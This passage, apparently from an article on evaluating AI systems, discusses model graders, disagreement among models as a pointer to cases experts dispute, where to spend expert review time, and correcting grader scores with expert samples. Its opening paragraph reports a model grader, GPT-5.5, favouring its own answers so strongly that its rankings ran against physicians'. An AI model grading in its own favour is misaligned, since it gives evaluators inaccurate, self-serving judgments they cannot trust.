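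A model grader's preference for its own answers is a particular problem when the grader ranks systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, frontier models made the same blind comparisons as the 149 physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ordered the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings had an average correlation of −.20 with the physicians'.

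### When models disagree

Disagreement among models may be more useful than their agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had 13 models apply yes-or-no labels to political texts from 14 published studies. For two of the studies, five specialists then independently labelled the ten texts on which the models disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same label.

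| | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts that divided models most |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| The study's own coders (PhD students) | 93% | 60% |
| Models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The specialists' agreement on the contested texts is not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. But each column has only 20 texts, and they came from the two extremes. The difference would have been smaller if the researchers had divided all the texts into two halves. The larger sample of 1,400 texts supports the pattern, since the models disagreed about three times as much where the three PhD students split as where they were unanimous.

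Disagreement among models misses many of the cases that people dispute. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight models on two sets of images that many people had labelled. When the models disagreed, people also disagreed 88% of the time for facial expressions and 85% of the time for everyday objects. But all eight models agreed on 46% of the facial expressions and 78% of the objects that people disagreed about. Agreement among all the models is therefore poor evidence that people would all agree, even though some of these images may be only slightly ambiguous, because the study seems to count any dissent as disagreement.

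The reliability of agreement between models can also depend on the label. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), agreement between two models was fairly reliable when both labelled an inquiry as manageable at home, but not when both labelled it as needing urgent review by a clinician. Developers would have to measure reliability for each label before letting cases where the models agree skip human review.

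### Where to spend the experts' time

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 answers with one expert label each and can afford second opinions on 200. Models disagree on 200 of them. If experts would split on 40% of those 200 and 7% of the rest, as in the extreme groups above, second opinions on those 200 would reveal 80 disputes, compared with about 27 for a random 200. The real advantage is probably smaller, and 56 disputes would remain hidden among the other 800 answers. But this is still much better than any method Borgohain and Mariathas found for predicting disputes in HealthBench, though they did not test disagreement among models.

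But this sends experts to the cases they are least able to settle. If two specialists agree only 60% of the time, one more label adds little. They may do more good by using the contested cases to improve the instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, clearer rules for one task raised agreement among the three coders from an alpha of .27 to .64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with the coders. The new rules may have raised agreement partly by making an arbitrary choice, as the VERA-MH form does about disclosing that a chatbot is an AI.

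*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this use of expert time on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Six models labelled 6,595 tutor remarks, choosing from 30 categories. Two education experts then each labelled 60 of the most informative disputed remarks and explained their choices, and another model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. The table shows how often models following each version matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks.

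| Instructions | Match with expert labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' first version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model without expert help | 53.1% |
| Experts' version after six more months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten using experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The labelling took each expert about three hours, compared with an estimated 300 hours for the whole original project. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the experts did the labelling after the six months, when they already knew the categories well. The study covers only one project, and the same two experts supplied both the advice and the test labels, so it can't show that other experts would agree with the improved instructions. The second row still shows that models could find the hard cases but couldn't resolve them without the experts.

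Like adjudication, targeted review should be paired with a random sample to catch errors where the labels agree. This applies to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, which drew the physicians' 50 questions from a list ranked by how far the old and recomputed labels differed.

A random sample has another use. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes keeping the expert grades in the final result instead of discarding them after the check. In a simple version, the evaluator takes the grader's average over all the answers and corrects it by the average difference between experts and grader on the sample:

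$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader (all)} + \big(\text{experts (sample)} - \text{grader (sample)}\big).$$

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of 5,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 78% and experts accept 70%, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 80 − 8 = 72%. If the grader and the experts differ on 10% of the sample, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the experts' grades alone. If they differ on 20%, the grader hardly improves the estimate. More elaborate versions of this correction do somewhat better, but a grader that often differs from experts can't replace many of them.

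*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* used a related method to estimate how much more of the required content one set of answers covered than another. The model grader's scores on all 179 questions gave a gain of 10.0 percentage points. Correcting this with expert labels on 22 questions raised the estimate to 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The experts agreed with the grader about the direction of the gain, but 22 questions were too few to establish its size.
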